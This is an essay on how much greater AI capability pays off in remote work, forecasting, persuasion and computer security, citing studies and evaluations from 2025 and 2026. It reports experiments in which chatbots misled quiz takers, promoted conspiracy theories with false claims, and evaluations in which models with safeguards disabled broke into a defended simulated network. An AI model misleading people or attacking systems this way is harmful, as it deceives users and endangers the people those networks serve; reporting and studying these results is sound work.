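Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), tested whether AI agents can do whole jobs, not just the easy parts. They collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, such as product designs, animated videos and small games. Half had taken the professional more than about 11 hours. The agents got the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the agents' work at least as good as the professional's.

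In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in the best score in 13 months is strong evidence against the idea that better models achieve little more, though the best model still fails on almost three in five projects.

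The value of an AI system that succeeds 41.3% of the time depends on what it costs to check its work. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a task, and running the system and checking its result costs $60. A client who always tries the system first avoids the $600 fee 41.3% of the time, which saves $248 on average, or $188 after paying for the system and the check. If the system and the check cost $250, the client saves nothing. Where only an expert can spot a bad result, checking may cost so much that the system changes very little.

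Much of research is judging ideas before anyone knows whether they will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, while the estimate for people was 77%. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 26, so its score is weak evidence of any skill. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

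AI systems do much better at research when they can try an idea and measure the result. Also in August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A model judging proposals gets no such measurements. The experts may also have chosen the worse proposal in some pairs, which would make the models' scores hard to interpret.

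AI has changed the US economy little so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money is spent on imports, which don't count towards GDP. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, so for a while they would be much the same even if the AI were useless. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

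Economists who emphasise bottlenecks are not surprised. Some of them speak of O-rings, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* although nearly everything else on it worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by the economist Chad Jones. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A standard formula gives the same result:

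GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^k

Here s is the share of inputs that become free and unlimited, and k measures how easily people can substitute plentiful inputs for those still scarce. Jones's figure corresponds to s = 0.5 and k = 0.25. The table shows how much the answer depends on s and k.

| Share of inputs automated | Rise in GDP if k = 0.25 | Rise in GDP if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
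| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |

Nobody knows what k would be in an economy full of AI, and the formula leaves out what the replaced workers would do next. But in both columns, automating the last tenth of the economy adds far more than automating the first half. So we would expect small gains at this stage even if AI eventually transforms the economy.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to these weak links. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might be detectable some time after 2100. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. They could accept the formula and still disagree about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks, including the physical ones.

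### Forecasting

Political forecasting is a better test of whether intelligence has low returns, because a forecaster doesn't have to build anything or get permission, and everyone eventually finds out who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, because they thought people were already close to the irreducible error, the part that no forecaster can eliminate.

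Some people forecast better than others. The best, called superforecasters, were first identified in large tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most direct comparison with AI. A team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is roughly:

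Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 65.5%, the bots would score −20. The table shows the bots' average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
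| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is equivalent to the bots assigning a probability of 79.8% to events that the professionals put at 80%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the summer's individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

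A second comparison, ForecastBench, is more favourable to AI, but its evidence about people is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. A program generates half of the test's questions from data such as share prices, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these in early results. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions.

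However, the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that a comparison with people who stopped taking part two years ago isn't a real contest. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its own estimate gets less reliable with time.

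The market questions have another weakness, because forecasters can see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the entrants did worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of entrants, the paper found that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. Two forecasters who stay close to the market price will look equally good, even if they differ greatly in skill.

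In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much oil would cost. According to Hindustan Times, the developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

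Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held so far. AI systems have caught up with trained teams but not clearly passed them, so it was premature to call the prediction false. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that people were already near the limit of what anyone can know, is harder to judge. If it is right, the bots' scores should level off about where they are now. If the scores keep rising, some of the error that looked irreducible could in fact be reduced.

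There are signs that forecasting bots can still improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company and used to doubt that AI could compete notes that bots still fail to open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability. He thinks their judgement is generally worse than a good human forecaster's, but that they make up for it with research. In half an hour, a bot can do work that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic, and for another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

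Information also mattered in an informal test before the American midterm elections in November 2026. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots who would win. When they could read polls and betting markets, all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would take both houses of Congress. Without them, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. Anyone who could read the polls could have made the better forecast, so greater intelligence could add little.

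AI forecasts are already cheaper than human ones. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one of the AI start-ups charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Professional forecasters now use AI for their own research, so the human forecasts in these comparisons are partly the work of AI too.

Some people have made money from AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times, one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, doubling the money almost 16 times. The developer could not keep doubling it, because large bets move the price and the number of people to bet against is limited. The return was the sixth-best in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical bot would earn. Another company's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% in about three months.

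To gain power, a forecaster would need to know what would happen if it acted, not just what will happen. Someone who reads polls can know who will win an election without knowing how to change the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional "what would happen if" questions, and that experts think they are still behind the best people. Researchers are now testing conditional forecasting in a strategy game, where they can go back to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

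### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Schoenegger and colleagues came close to testing this in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). About 1,200 people took part in an online quiz. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and most chatted with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The partner was either another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

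Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions about 7.6 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. When Claude argued for wrong answers, they believed it often enough that they earned less money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople. Misleading someone about a quiz question is also much easier than persuading them to give up their savings.

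The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people the models hadn't tried to persuade. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had initially disagreed. Around 40% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.

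Greater general ability made models only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told to pack their arguments with facts. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Many of the factual claims were wrong, including nearly 30% of those made by the most persuasive setup.

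Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

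Chatbots can also make people more likely to believe false claims. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026) on 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against the theory. A second conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and GPT-4o was far less able to promote the theories when instructed to use only accurate information.

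These experiments show that machines can persuade people more effectively than ordinary people or advertisements do, but not that they can talk anyone into anything. The models tested are now old, so current ones may be more persuasive. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, which most voters won't do with a campaign. If a chatbot talks to one voter in 50 and changes the votes of four in every hundred of them, it changes eight votes in every 10,000, enough to decide only a very close election. A company whose chatbot already talks to hundreds of millions of people would have a much larger audience, even without a more intelligent model.

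### Computer security

Greater AI ability has had larger and faster effects in computer security than in work, forecasting or persuasion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

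AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to beat. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten it without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a successful run |
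|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The run and cost figures come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would get the same result about one time in 20. But the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the median run took about 15 hours.

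The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* adds that the network had no real users, no cloud systems and nobody watching for intruders. A security team that noticed the attack might have stopped it at any point in the 15 hours. The result shows what the models can do to a well-built network that nobody is defending. Many small organisations have networks that are less well built and no better monitored.

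The models still have limits when they attack real products. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top, "elite" category.

AI progress on security tasks has been fast and has sped up. AISI measures how long each task would take a human expert, and finds the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

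Security suits AI systems partly because it is usually clear within seconds whether something tried on a computer has worked, and almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails in a simulation. Developers can therefore let a model practise on thousands of networks, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. Forecasting companies try to create similar conditions by giving a bot only the information available before some past event, checking its prediction, wiping its memory and starting again. Nobody can do this for predictions about which research proposal will look wise in five years.

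The other advantage is that an attack can be digital from start to finish. An intruder that gets into a network can immediately copy its files or shut it down without anyone's permission, whereas a drug designed by a machine has to go through laboratory work, patient trials and regulatory approval before it can be used. Attacks mostly avoid the bottlenecks that protect the rest of the economy from sudden change, so these results are what the bottleneck explanation predicts. They are strong evidence against the view that returns to intelligence are low everywhere.

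Repairing software flaws takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about one in 23 had a recorded fix. Some reports were probably recent, so the share should rise.

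A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm that each flaw is real, change the code and make sure the change breaks nothing else. AI can write the fix in minutes, but everyone who uses the software still has to install it, and a hospital may not be able to switch off its systems to do that. Defenders therefore face more bottlenecks than attackers, so the same improvement in AI may help attackers sooner.

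Attackers have so far used few of the new flaws. VulnCheck found that the share they exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026. But the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, so attackers were using about 1,400, roughly twice as many as the year before.
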